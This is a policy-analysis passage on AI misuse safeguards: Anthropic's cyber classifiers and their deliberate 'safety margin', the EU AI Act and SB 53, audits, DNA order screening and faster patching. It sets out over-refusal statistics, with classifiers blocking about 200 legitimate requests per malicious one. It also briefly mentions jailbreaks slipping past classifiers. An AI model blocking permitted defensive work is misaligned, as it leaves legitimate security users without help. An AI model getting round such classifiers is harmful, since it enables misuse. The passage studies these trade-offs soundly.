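- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, and finding flaws that other models can't. Anthropic blocks this until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.
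- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows much of this but blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign:** debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Any blocks are likely to be mistakes.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should then unlock only requests that were probably harmless.

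Defenders bear much of the burden of this margin. Suppose one hacking-related request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers block 99% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. They then block about 200 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That may be justified to stop an attack on a hospital, but not to stop a routine scan that the attacker could run with another tool. Even reading about the subject can trigger the classifiers. Resilient Cyber's author was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the system switched him to Opus 4.8.

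Anthropic can reply that he still got an answer from a model that had recently been its best. Developers can also shrink the margin as their classifiers improve, and exempt people whose identity and work they have checked. But a large security firm can pass these checks more easily than a student or volunteer.

### Audits and legal duties

Most of these measures are voluntary. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that sets out which abilities would trigger extra safeguards, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. A C+ means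 that testing is uneven and has little outside input. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

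Large fines can give developers some of the incentive they lack when the harm falls on others, but only if regulators are likely to notice weak safeguards. If a developer sees a 10% chance of a €600 million fine, its expected cost is €60 million. At a 0.1% chance, the expected cost is €600,000, which may be less than the price of better safeguards.

Independent audits would make weak safeguards easier to notice if the auditors adapt their attacks instead of replaying a fixed list. But an audit before release can miss later changes, like the ones to GPT-5.5's safeguards that AISI couldn't check. It's too early to tell whether the European or Californian rules have prevented any attacks.

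The European and Californian laws apply their strictest duties only to models trained with enormous computing power, which spares most smaller developers, who may object that they can't afford these measures. The safeguards are also getting cheaper to run, as Anthropic's probe showed, though the best ones took more than a year to build.

### Barriers outside the model

Some defences work whichever model the attacker uses. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. They may still refuse an order from someone who has perfect instructions from an open-weight model.

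A buyer can evade screening by finding a company that doesn't screen, or by splitting an order so that each company sees only a harmless piece. Screening would work best if every supplier had to do it and suppliers could compare suspicious orders. It also does nothing about chemical weapons, or about someone who already has a sample of the pathogen.

Against hacking, the closest equivalent is faster patching. In June 2026, the US cyber defence agency CISA cut the time federal agencies have to deal with serious flaws to three days, citing the threat from AI (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*). If an agency used to take 15 days, attackers would have 80% less time to exploit a flaw after its patch came out. The deadline doesn't shorten the period before that, when only the attackers know about the flaw. It applies only to federal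 agencies, and hospitals and power companies may be unable to match it because they have to check that a patch won't break equipment they can't switch off.
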